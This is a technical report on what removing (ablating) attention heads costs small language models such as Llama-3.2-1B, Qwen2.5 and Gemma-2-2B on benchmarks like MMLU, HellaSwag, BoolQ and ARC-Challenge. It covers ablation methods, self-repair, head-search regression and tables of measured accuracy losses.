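# What Removing Attention Heads Costs Small Language Models on General Benchmarks

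## Attention heads, small models and the benchmarks used to test them

An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel in each layer of a transformer, the neural network design behind almost all current language models. Heads move information between words. Researchers can switch off a head and leave the rest of the model unchanged, which is called ablation, then test what the model can no longer do. The damage is a particular concern in small language models, here those with up to about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These models have fewer heads than large ones, and some score only slightly better than guessing even when intact.

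### What one head computes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each position in the text separately. Both parts compute something from the current vectors and add the result back. The vector at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added, a running sum that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

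The vector xᵢ is the residual stream at position i. A head has four learned matrices, Q, K, V and O, and works in four steps.

1. It multiplies each position's vector by Q, K and V, which gives that position a query, a key and a value.
2. It takes the dot product of the query at position i with the key at position i and at every earlier position j. A function named softmax turns these scores into weights Aᵢⱼ, which are positive and add up to 1.
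3. It averages the values using those weights: rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ.
4. It multiplies rᵢ by the output matrix O, and the layer adds the product to xᵢ.

Queries and keys determine which tokens a head attends to, while values and the output matrix determine what information it copies from them. For example, in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model than those covered here, one head attends mostly to the first number in an addition problem and another head to the second.

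Elhage and colleagues point out that the heads of a layer are independent and additive. The layer's attention output is a plain sum with one term per head, so removing a head deletes one term and leaves its neighbours' terms unchanged. Later layers then read an altered residual stream, and their outputs shift as well. (What the experimenter puts in the missing term's place, zeros or an average, also affects the outcome.)

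This account leaves out normalisation, the rescaling of vectors that keeps training stable, which matters for one model family. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a design that normalises each attention layer's output as well as its input, so deleting one head also rescales what the other heads in that layer contribute.

### Labels, groups and head counts

Researchers name a head by its layer and its position in that layer, so L1H29 is head 29 of layer 1. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most detailed removal experiments on small models. It counts layers and heads from 0, so its L1H29 is the thirtieth head of the second layer.

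Most recent small models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. This saves memory when the model runs. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 12 query heads and 2 sets of keys and values per layer for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so six heads share each set. Gemma-2-2B has 8 query heads and 4 sets, so two heads share each set. In removal experiments, "head" normally means a query head, and removing one leaves the shared keys and values in place for the rest of its group.

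The grouping may affect which heads matter together. Bair and colleagues sometimes found that several heads important for one task were in the same group. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, three of the five heads they identified for school mathematics problems were heads 0, 1 and 6 of layer 27. Bair and colleagues suggest that the skill may depend on the shared keys and values, which several heads use in parallel.

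| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Five heads as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 32 | 512 | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 12 | 336 | 1.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 8 | 208 | 2.4% |

Removing the same number of heads cuts more from Gemma than from Llama. The heads also differ in width. Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 dimensions as common head widths, whereas a head in Gemma-2-2B has 256. Comparing "five heads removed" across model families is therefore only approximate.

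Published head counts also need checking. Bair and colleagues list Qwen2.5-3B with 32 layers and 512 heads, while the Qwen Team lists 36 layers of 16 heads, or 576 heads in total. The Qwen Team's figure must be right, because the heads that Bair and colleagues identified in this model include L33H11, which is in a layer that a 32-layer model would not have.

### Four general tests

Bair and colleagues checked for side effects with four public benchmarks, all of which other researchers use widely.

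MMLU consists of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. In HellaSwag, the model being tested reads the start of a short passage about an everyday activity and picks which of four endings follows. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the test's makers kept the ones that fooled other models. BoolQ pairs yes-or-no questions typed into Google with Wikipedia passages, so it is mostly a reading test. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions that two simple algorithms, one based on text search and the other on word co-occurrence, both got wrong.

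| Test | Options | Questions usually scored | Chance floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 14,042 | 25% |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 10,042 | 25% |
| BoolQ | 2 | 3,270 | 50% |
| ARC-Challenge | 4, with rare exceptions | 1,172 | about 25% |

The chance floor is the accuracy that guessing gives. For BoolQ, the 50% floor is too low a baseline, because about 62% of the scored questions have the answer yes and a model that always answered yes would score about 62%. The intact Llama-3.2-1B that Bair and colleagues tested scored 69.5%.

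On all four tests, the scoring program normally gives the model a question and compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. The question counts as correct if the right option has the highest probability. For MMLU, the program usually shows the model all four options and compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. For HellaSwag, it compares the probabilities of the endings themselves, usually with a correction for length, since longer texts are less probable because they have more tokens. For BoolQ, it compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

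Scoring depends only on how the options rank, even if the model gives all of them very little probability. When Bair and colleagues removed L1H29 from Llama 3.1 8B (again a larger model), the model gave extremely low probability to every option on these tests. A scoring program still picks the most probable of the four, and it will be right about a quarter of the time. The method also misses damage to writing, since a model could rank options well and still repeat one sentence endlessly when asked for a paragraph.

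### How near the floor small models start

Developers usually report MMLU scores "5-shot", with five solved examples before each question. In this setting, the Qwen Team reports 60.9 for the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B and 65.6 for the 3B model, and the Gemma Team reports 52.2 for Gemma-2-2B. Meta's figures for Llama 3.2, which NVIDIA reproduces in its model documentation, are 58 for the 3B base model and 32.2 for the 1B. Before any heads are removed, the smallest of these models, Llama 3.2 1B, therefore scores about 7 points above guessing, and Qwen2.5-1.5B scores about 36 points above it.

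Those figures are for base models, which have been trained only on raw text. Bair and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions, which are trained further to follow requests, and measured 45.9 for the 1B Llama. That is roughly 21 points above the floor, three times the base model's margin.

The testing set-up also changes scores, sometimes by more than the effects that removal experiments are designed to detect. The Gemma Team ran MMLU under 12 combinations of prompt format and scoring method, and Gemma-2-2B's scores had a standard deviation of 2.1 points. For the same model on HellaSwag with ten solved examples, the Gemma Team reports 72.9 and the Qwen Team reports 74.6.

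The gap is far wider on ARC-Challenge. Meta reports 69.1 for the base Llama-3.2-3B, and Bair and colleagues report 46.4 for the instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning is unlikely to have removed enough knowledge of school science to lower the score by 23 points. The difference more likely comes from the scoring. Meta scored the answer letter after 25 solved examples, whereas the open-source test software that Bair and colleagues drew on normally scores the text of each option on this benchmark and never shows the model the options together. Comparing an ablated model's accuracy with a developer's published score is therefore uninformative, and the intact model must be run on the same test, in the same format and with the same software.

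### Capability cost

The quantity of interest is the difference between those two runs. For a model M, a set of removed heads H and a test T:

capability cost = accuracy of M on T − accuracy of M without H on T

Cost is measured in percentage points, and a negative cost means that the model improved. Bair and colleagues use the same difference to measure a head's importance, but their tables show the change in accuracy, so a cost of 5 points appears there as −5.

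Removing L1H29 from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B lowered its MMLU accuracy from 45.9 to 24.7, a drop of 21.2 points. The ablated model was guessing, so no removal could have lowered the score much further. The base model, which starts at 32.2, would have lost only about 7 points if it had also been reduced to guessing. Raw losses can therefore mislead when models have different starting scores, and some analysts prefer to express a loss as a share of the model's original margin above chance.

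Averaging can also hide a drop on a single test. Bair and colleagues summarise side effects as the mean change over the four tests. If a removal lowers the MMLU score by 4 points and leaves the other three unchanged, the mean drop is 1 point, which looks negligible. The separate scores are a better guide when a paper reports them.

### Why anyone removes heads

The oldest motive for removing heads is compression, since a model with fewer heads takes less memory and can run faster. To get these savings, an engineer has to delete a head's matrices, because the computer still does the work if its output is only set to zero. Other researchers remove heads to learn how a model works. If removing a head sharply lowers accuracy on arithmetic and changes nothing else, the head is necessary for arithmetic. Bair and colleagues stress that such heads are not sufficient, because in preliminary experiments,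 models that kept only the heads for a task did quite poorly at it.

The third motive is to suppress something unwanted. Bair and colleagues searched for heads that profanity depends on, and for heads that contribute to performance on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Because deleting a few heads requires no retraining, it is an attractive method if it leaves the model's other abilities intact.

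In an influential early study, *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads from an English-to-French translation system and from BERT, a Google model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They first zeroed heads one at a time. In the translation system's encoder, which reads the English sentence, only 8 of the 96 heads changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount when removed, and four of those eight removals improved it. The most damaging removal in the encoder lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 36.05 to 35.52.

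They then removed heads cumulatively, starting with those estimated to be least important. They could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation system and 40% of those in BERT without noticeable harm, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Deleting half of BERT's heads outright made it up to 17.5% faster on large batches, but only 1.9% faster on one example at a time. One exception to the general redundancy was the translation system's last layer of attention between the two languages, where keeping only the best head lowered the system's score by 13.56 BLEU.

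These results do not carry over directly to today's small models. Michel and colleagues tested each system only on the task it was trained for, and they cautioned that their test sets were specific and rather small. They repeated the single-head removals on a second dataset for each system and found that the effects correlated, but the second dataset posed the same kind of task. A head that is useless for comparing two sentences may be needed for recalling chemistry, and a general-purpose model has to do both. The architectures also differ. BERT reads a text in both directions, and neither system shared keys and values among its heads. L1H29, one of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B, is a counterexample to any general claim that single heads are dispensable.

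The order of removal matters most for safety work. Michel and colleagues were able to remove 20% and 40% of heads by taking out the least important ones first, which is the right order for making a model smaller. Suppressing a behaviour requires removing the heads it depends on, and those may be among the heads whose removal harms the model most.

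## How a head is removed, and why the method changes the result

To switch off a head, an experimenter has to replace its output with something else. Zeros are the obvious choice, but researchers also use averages, outputs taken from other texts, and weakened copies of the original. The choice can change the measured drop in benchmark scores and sometimes which heads appear to matter.

### Four replacements for one term

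At a given position, let x be the vector that enters an attention layer. Let cₕ be what head h adds to it, which is the head's weighted average of values rₕ multiplied by its output matrix Oₕ. In a layer with H heads, the vector after attention is

y = x + c₁ + c₂ + … + c_H, where cₕ = Oₕrₕ

Ablating head k changes only the term cₖ.

| Method | What replaces cₖ |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The average of cₖ over a reference set of texts |
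| Resample ablation | The cₖ that the head produced on another, randomly chosen text |
| Scaling | α × cₖ, usually with α between 0 and 1 |

Zero, mean and resample ablation all delete the information about the current text in the head's output. Scaling the output by α weakens that information but keeps it, except when α is 0, which is the same as zero ablation. In Gemma 2 models, all of these methods also rescale the neighbouring heads because of the extra normalisation.

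Zero ablation is exactly equivalent to setting some of the model's stored weights to zero. Software normally stores a layer's output matrices side by side in one large matrix, [O₁ O₂ … O_H], and multiplies it by the vectors r₁ to r_H stacked into one long vector, which gives O₁r₁ + O₂r₂ + … + O_Hr_H. Setting the columns of Oₖ to zero makes Oₖrₖ zero for any rₖ, so head k adds nothing at any position in any text. Each head in Llama-3.2-1B is 64 numbers wide, so removing L1H29 means zeroing columns 1,856 to 1,919 of that layer's matrix, counting from 0. These columns hold about 131,000 of the model's 1.2 billion weights.

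An engineer can also make mean ablation permanent by zeroing the same columns and adding the average cₖ to the layer's attention output as a constant. Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models have no such constant there, so the edited model needs slightly different code. Resample ablation is only suitable for experiments, because it needs a second text for every input.

### A toy example

Suppose a head adds just two numbers to the residual stream, and on three texts it adds (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, 0). The average is (4, 0). The first number is the same for all three texts, so only the second gives any information about which text the model is reading.

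| | Text A | Text B | Text C | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | (4, 1) | (4, −1) | (4, 0) | 0 |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 16.7 |
| Mean ablation | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.7 |
| Resampling, each text taking the next one's output | (4, −1) | (4, 0) | (4, 1) | 2.0 |
| Scaling by ½ | (2, 0.5) | (2, −0.5) | (2, 0) | 4.2 |

Mean ablation deletes only the part that varies, and it changes nothing on text C. Zero ablation also deletes the constant 4, which a later layer may rely on. If a unit in that layer switches on only when the first number exceeds 3, it is on for all three texts in the intact model and after mean ablation, but zeroing the head turns it off for all three. Accuracy could then fall on questions that don't depend on the head's information. Halving the head preserves the difference between the texts, but it disturbs the stream more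 than mean ablation does and also turns that unit off.

Resampling replaces a head's output on one text with its output on another, so later layers get wrong information, whereas mean ablation would give them none.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda has made the same objection to zeroing, using the example of a head that always adds 100. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) cites his argument and applies it to a small transformer trained on number sequences. Mean-ablating its first-layer heads raised the average squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which suggests those heads' outputs hardly depended on the input.

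Some heads in language models may be close to this extreme. In Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model than those covered here, Bair and colleagues found that L0H31, a first-layer head, attends overwhelmingly to the marker that opens every text. The marker's vector is always the same in that layer, so the head must add nearly the same output each time. Zeroing the head still lowered the average score on the four general tests by 13.2 points. Much of that loss may come from removing this constant output, which mean ablation would have kept.

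### How much the methods differ in real models

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can hurt a model. "Deletion" is the loss of information about the text. "Spoofing" is the harm done by the replacement itself. It can make the model treat the text as a different one, as resampling does in the toy example, or give later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training, as zeroing does.

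To estimate how much of the measured damage is spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant that does the least harm when it replaces a component's output, a method they call optimal ablation. No replacement that ignores the text can do less harm on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and can't beat the best constant in it. Any extra loss under another method must therefore be spoofing.

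Li and Janson compared the methods on both attention heads and feed-forward networks in GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. For a typical component, nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing therefore came from inserting zeros rather than from losing the component's information. They measured loss as the distance from the intact model's own predictions, which is more sensitive than accuracy, so a benchmark score might show smaller differences.

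Bair and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3.1 8B is more reassuring. They removed the five heads their search found most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems the model solves in writing, then tested the model on simple arithmetic and the general benchmarks too.

| Change in accuracy, points | GSM8K | Arithmetic | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −1.0 ± 0.8 |
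| Mean ablation | −36.3 ± 5.9 | −55.4 ± 9.4 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

Zeroing the heads lowered mathematics scores by 4 to 5 points more than mean ablation did, which is less than the variation between repeated runs (the ± figures are standard deviations over four runs). The loss on general benchmarks was the same. These heads evidently matter because of what they compute about each problem. However, Bair and colleagues found them by zeroing heads, so the comparison can't show whether a search using mean ablation would have picked others. It also covers only one model, which is above this report's size limit.

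Zero ablation and mean ablation can identify different heads as important. In an informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the experimenter ablated heads in layer 12 one at a time and measured the activity of an internal feature that responds to repeated words. Zeroing head 3 cut the feature's activity by 57%, while zeroing head 2 had almost no effect. Under mean ablation, head 3 raised the activity by 7%, and head 2 had the largest effect, an increase of 14%. Nobody appears to have replicated this experiment, and it measured one feature's activity rather than benchmark accuracy. Li and Janson also found that the ranking of components in GPT-2 small depends on the method. Their reference was a more careful ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero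 ablation.

In other comparisons, the method mattered less. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of heads that continue ordered sequences such as the days of the week, found that its results barely changed when it switched from mean to resample ablation. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) used mean ablation to remove up to 20% of the heads from 12 models, ten of which have fewer than 3 billion parameters. Its main conclusions also held when it replaced each removed head's output with zeros or with the output of another randomly chosen head. Conclusions about large groups of heads probably depend less on the method than conclusions about a single head.

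### The case for zeroing anyway

Zero ablation needs no reference texts, so two laboratories that zero the same head make exactly the same change. With mean ablation, they would first have to agree on which texts to average over. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) also describes zeroing as a clear test of necessity, because it removes the head's entire contribution.

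Zeroing has a known drawback for researchers who want to find the smallest part of a model that can do a task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both methods and found that zeroing required keeping more components to maintain good performance, since removing even an irrelevant component could disturb the relevant ones above it.

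The method should depend on the purpose of the test. Zeroing a head can overstate how much its information matters, because it also removes the constant part of the head's output. But if a developer releases a model with the head zeroed, users get the damage from the missing constant too, and mean ablation would underestimate that damage. A developer who finds the damage too great can release the mean-ablated version instead, after checking that the unwanted behaviour still disappears, since the constant may be part of what produces it.

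### Which positions, and which part of the head

Zeroing columns removes a head at every token. An experimenter can also intervene while the model runs to remove the head only at the last token, where the model predicts its answer. This usually lowers benchmark scores less, because the head still works normally while the model processes the question.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows that the effect of removing a head can depend heavily on which tokens it is removed at. The experiments used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters; no comparable test on small models is available. Quirke zeroed a head at every token, then restored its normal output at either the question's tokens or the answer's tokens, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. For head L0H0 of Qwen2.5-7B, on questions about clock times, restoring the question's tokens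 repaired 82% of the damage and restoring the answer's tokens repaired 6%. For L23H12 in the same model, on arithmetic, the figures were 2% and 100%. Ablating only the answer's tokens would therefore detect L23H12's effect but miss almost all of L0H0's.

The benchmark's format also changes the effect of ablating a head only at the last token. An MMLU score depends on the model's prediction at a single position, but a HellaSwag score depends on every token of each ending, so this ablation would leave most of the HellaSwag score unaffected.

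In grouped-query attention, several query heads share keys and values, so the choice of what to zero also determines how many heads are removed. Zeroing one query head's columns leaves the rest of its group working, but zeroing the group's shared values removes every head in it, because each then averages zeros. Zeroing the shared keys leaves all the heads active but makes their attention scores equal, so each adds a plain average of the values at every position up to the current one.

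### Several heads at once

The cost of removing two heads together may differ from the sum of their separate costs. The difference is the interaction between them:

interaction(a, b) = cost of removing both − cost of removing a − cost of removing b

If two heads do unrelated work, the interaction is about zero. It is positive if each head can do the other's work, because the damage appears only when both are removed. It is negative if the heads are steps in the same computation, because removing either one disrupts the computation and removing the other does no further harm.

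The chance floor also produces negative interactions. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing L1H29 alone reduces the model to guessing on MMLU, and removing L1H31 alone lowers the score by a similar 21.8 points. Removing both can't lower the score much further, so the interaction must be about −22 points. That number reflects the limits of the test and is almost no evidence of how the two heads work together.

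For larger sets, the same calculation takes the loss from removing all the heads together and subtracts the losses from removing each one alone. Quirke's results allow this for sets of five heads, again in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The loss is measured as the drop in the natural logarithm of the correct answer's probability, which can keep falling below the level of random guessing. A drop of 0.545 means the probability fell by about 42%.

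| Model and questions | Sum of five single losses | Joint loss | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, properties of numbers | 0.631 | 0.545 | −0.086 |
| Llama-3-8B, arithmetic | 0.184 | 0.166 | −0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, properties of numbers | 0.286 | 0.242 | −0.044 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 0.385 | 0.364 | −0.021 |
| Mistral-7B, properties of numbers | 0.718 | 0.543 | −0.175 |
| Mistral-7B, arithmetic | 1.062 | 0.951 | −0.111 |

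All six interactions are negative, with sizes from 5% to 24% of the summed losses. Adding up the single losses would therefore have given a fair but slightly high estimate of the joint loss here. Each row is based on only 25 questions. Bair and colleagues rely on similar additivity when they search for important heads by knocking out random sets, and they treat interactions as noise.

Joint removal can also mislead when two groups of heads overlap. Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, with function-vector heads, which encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. They measured how well each model could learn a task from ten examples. Removing the top induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads. But when they kept the strongest function-vector heads in place, removing induction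 heads from models above 1 billion parameters did about the same damage as removing random heads. A few heads that belonged to both groups had caused most of the apparent effect.

### Self-repair

Removing a head often changes a model's output less than the head's own contribution would suggest, because later components partly compensate for the removal. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this effect in Llama-7B and in six smaller Pythia and GPT-2 models of up to about 1 billion parameters.

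Their measure uses logits, the scores that a model gives to candidate tokens before softmax turns them into probabilities. The final residual stream is a sum, so Rushing and Nanda could calculate how much each head added directly to the correct next token's logit. They call this the head's direct effect. They then resample-ablated each head on ordinary text, up to a million tokens per model, and recorded how far the logit really moved:

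self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. After resampling, its direct effect is close to zero, so the logit should fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of all seven models. It was usually incomplete, so ablation still did some damage on average. It also varied widely from token to token, and later components sometimes overcompensated, which improved the prediction. When heads in early layers were ablated, later components often performed worse and added to the damage.

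Part of the repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before computing its logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains, including other components' support for the correct token. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this effect makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. How often the amplification occurs depends on the ablation method. For one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the amplification occurred on 91% of tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zeroing. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation partly for this reason.

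Another part of the repair comes from neurons in the feed-forward networks that normally cancel some of what a head adds. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, and the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. A few neurons often account for much of the repair, but they differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

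Rushing and Nanda also suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, with a later one acting only if an earlier one hasn't. In that case, single-head tests can badly underestimate the effect of removing several heads together. Suppose that head B takes over whenever head A is missing. Removing A alone doesn't lower the score because B does the job, and removing B alone doesn't lower it because A has already done the job. Removing both might lower the score by 10 points, an interaction of +10 that neither single-head test would reveal.

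Quirke's negative interactions don't rule this out. Those sets contain heads that did clear damage when removed alone, which would rarely be true of a head with a good backup. The risk is greater for someone who picks heads that each appeared harmless to remove, since this favours heads with backups.

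## Removing one to five heads from Llama and Qwen models

Removing the five heads that Llama-3.2-1B most needs for school mathematics lowers its average on the four general tests by 1.0 point, while removing a single head that many skills share lowers that average by about 23 points. Both results come from Bair and colleagues, who tested instruction-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion. For each of four skills, they searched for the heads it relies on, zeroed the top five, and reran that skill's test and the general tests.

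### Finding heads by removing random sets

The simplest search removes each head alone and reruns the test, which takes 512 runs for Llama-3.2-1B. For tests such as school mathematics, Bair and colleagues instead remove several heads per run and work out afterwards which ones caused the losses.

1. Draw 200 random sets of heads, each containing about 1% of the model's heads, or five. The draw spreads the removals evenly, so each head appears in about two sets.
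2. Zero the heads in one set, give the model 100 problems from GSM8K and record its accuracy. Restore the heads and repeat for the other sets.
3. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from which heads were missing.
4. Take the five heads with the most negative coefficients, remove them together and run the full test.

Removing each head about equally often matters with so few runs. If each head had an independent 1% chance of removal in each of 200 runs, about 13% of heads would never be removed.

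The regression is a Lasso, a standard method for picking out a few important variables from many. Let yᵢ be the accuracy in run i, and let zᵢⱼ be 1 if that run removed head j and 0 otherwise. The Lasso chooses a baseline b and one coefficient wⱼ per head to minimise

(1/2m) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where m is the number of runs. The first term measures how badly the coefficients predict the recorded accuracies. The second charges for every coefficient that isn't zero, at a rate λ that Bair and colleagues set to 0.01. Without that charge, 200 runs could not determine 512 coefficients, because infinitely many combinations would fit the data perfectly. With it, most coefficients become zero. If a run without heads 3, 40 and 77 scores badly and a run without heads 40, 77 and 200 scores normally, the cheapest explanation is a large negative coefficient for head 3.

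### Sparsity and additivity

The method assumes sparsity: only a few heads matter much for a given skill. This holds well for mathematics in the larger Llama 3.1 8B, where removing just two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, lowers GSM8K accuracy by about 35 points, most of the drop from removing five.

It also assumes additivity, meaning that the loss from removing a set of heads is roughly the sum of their separate losses. Quirke's sets of five heads came fairly close to this. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a case where additivity fails. When GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, three heads are mainly responsible for writing the name. Removing all three changed the model's 2.57-logit preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28 logits, because eight backup heads took over. Removing the three heads and their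 backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate losses.

A search over random sets would almost certainly miss such backups. If 200 runs each remove five random heads from Llama-3.2-1B, the chance that at least one run removes a particular pair is about 1.5%. Gong and colleagues found the backups in GPT-2 small by removing the three main heads first and then measuring how much each remaining head's effect grew. Ranking heads by this growth placed a backup above an ordinary head 94% of the time. Ranking them by the effect of removing each one alone did so 60% of the time, and guessing would do so 50% of the time.

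*ProxySPEX*, an alternative search method by Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), models interactions between heads directly. It fits decision trees to the results of random removals, then extracts the combinations of heads that matter. Butler and colleagues used it to prune heads from three-layer blocks of Llama 3.1 8B and tested the model on MMLU's high-school US history questions. Models pruned with ProxySPEX stayed more accurate than those pruned with a Lasso. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in deep layers than in early ones.

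Modelling interactions between heads brought little benefit when only five were removed. Bair and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K with the same 8B model. Their search took 300 runs and found heads whose removal lowered the score by 41.1 points, while ProxySPEX, which models interactions, took 500 runs and found heads whose removal lowered it by 41.9. They gave ProxySPEX a tenth of the 5,000 runs its developers used, but they also limited the search to layers 14 to 16, which contain both L15H13 and L16H21.

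When the heads' effects aren't additive, this affects which heads the search finds. It doesn't distort the benchmark losses reported below, because Bair and colleagues measured those by removing all five heads together.

### How much the search saves

Bair and colleagues also ran two exhaustive searches on the 8B model. The one-at-a-time search removes each head alone and picks the five whose removal does the most damage. The greedy search removes the most damaging head, retests every remaining head with that one gone, and repeats until it has removed five. MBPP is a set of short Python programming problems.

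| Search, Llama 3.1 8B | Runs | GSM8K cost (general cost) | MBPP cost (general cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5,120 | 55.4 (1.3) | 20.0 (0.3) |
| One at a time | 1,024 | 47.9 (2.4) | 17.0 (2.0) |
| Random sets with a Lasso | 100 for GSM8K, 200 for MBPP | 48.4 (1.1) | 16.0 (2.0) |

The random-set search matches the one-at-a-time search with at most a fifth as many runs. The greedy search finds sets of heads that do more damage, which is expected if interactions between heads matter somewhat.

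The search saves fewer runs on small models. The run counts in the table cover one search with its settings already chosen. Bair and colleagues recommend starting with 100, 200 and 300 sets at removal rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, and trying all nine combinations takes 1,800 runs. Testing each head of Llama-3.2-1B individually takes 512. For a model that small, it may be better to test every head and run the general tests at the same time.

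### What five heads cost the three small models

Besides mathematics and programming, Bair and colleagues tested rhyming and profanity, which they measured by counting swear words in answers to 12 prompts. Each cell below gives the loss on the skill, then the average loss on the four general tests. The figures are averages over three runs of the search with different random draws.

| Skill whose top five heads were removed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
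|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.8 / 1.0 | 40.8 / 1.3 | 31.7 / 0.7 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 6.9 / 1.2 | 10.4 / 1.0 | 49.0 / 1.8 |
| Profanity | 73.0 / 1.5 | 36.0 / 1.2 | 21.8 / 0.1 |
| Rhyming | 32.7 / 0.5 | 20.1 / 0.7 | 17.4 / 0.6 |

No loss on general benchmarks exceeds 2 points, and some of the skill losses are much larger. But the skill losses vary a lot between searches. The standard deviation is 25 points for profanity in Llama-3.2-1B and 16.3 points for rhyming in Llama-3.2-3B, where the average loss is 20.1 points.

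The separate scores for Llama-3.2-1B show what the general averages conceal.

| Heads removed from Llama-3.2-1B | HellaSwag | BoolQ | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Programming | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Profanity | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| Rhyming | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Removing the profanity heads lowered this model's MMLU score by 4.1 points, about a fifth of its original 21-point margin over guessing. The average drop of 1.5 points understates this loss.

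The name "mathematics heads" also fits the 1B model poorly. Removing the GSM8K heads lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic from 68.3 to 14.7 in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 51.7 to 49.7 in Llama-3.2-1B. The head lists are consistent with this difference. In the 3B model, L16H22 and L14H10 are among the top five heads for both GSM8K and arithmetic, while the 1B model's two lists share no heads. The 1B model could still add and multiply nearly as well as before, so it may have lost something else that GSM8K requires, such as the ability to understand the problem or write out several steps in order.

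Programming scores are also hard to interpret, because an MBPP answer counts only if the code runs and passes its tests. A model that starts formatting its answers wrongly can score zero even if it can still program. Formatting seems to affect even the intact models' scores, since Qwen2.5-14B scored 36.0 and Qwen2.5-3B scored 53.6, and the larger model is unlikely to be worse at programming. Removing five heads lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score from 53.6 to 4.6, which could reflect lost skill, broken formatting or both.

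Larger models lose more points when five heads are removed, and Bair and colleagues conclude that these models depend more heavily on a few heads. But larger models also start with higher scores. As a share of the intact GSM8K score, the loss shrinks with size in the Llama family, from 69% for the 1B model to 62% for the 3B and 52% for the 8B. On the programming benchmark MBPP, model family matters far more than size, with the three Llamas losing between 20% and 23% of their scores and the three Qwens losing between 91% and 100%.

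### Five random heads

A 1-point drop on general benchmarks means little unless we know how much removing five random heads would lower the score. Bair and colleagues ran this control only on Llama 3.1 8B, so the small models have no random-head baseline.

| Test, Llama 3.1 8B | Change after removing five random heads |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | −6.0 ± 5.8 |
| Arithmetic | +0.9 ± 3.9 |
| MBPP | −1.2 ± 2.3 |
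| HumanEval (Python functions) | −2.7 ± 1.8 |
| HellaSwag | −0.8 ± 0.5 |
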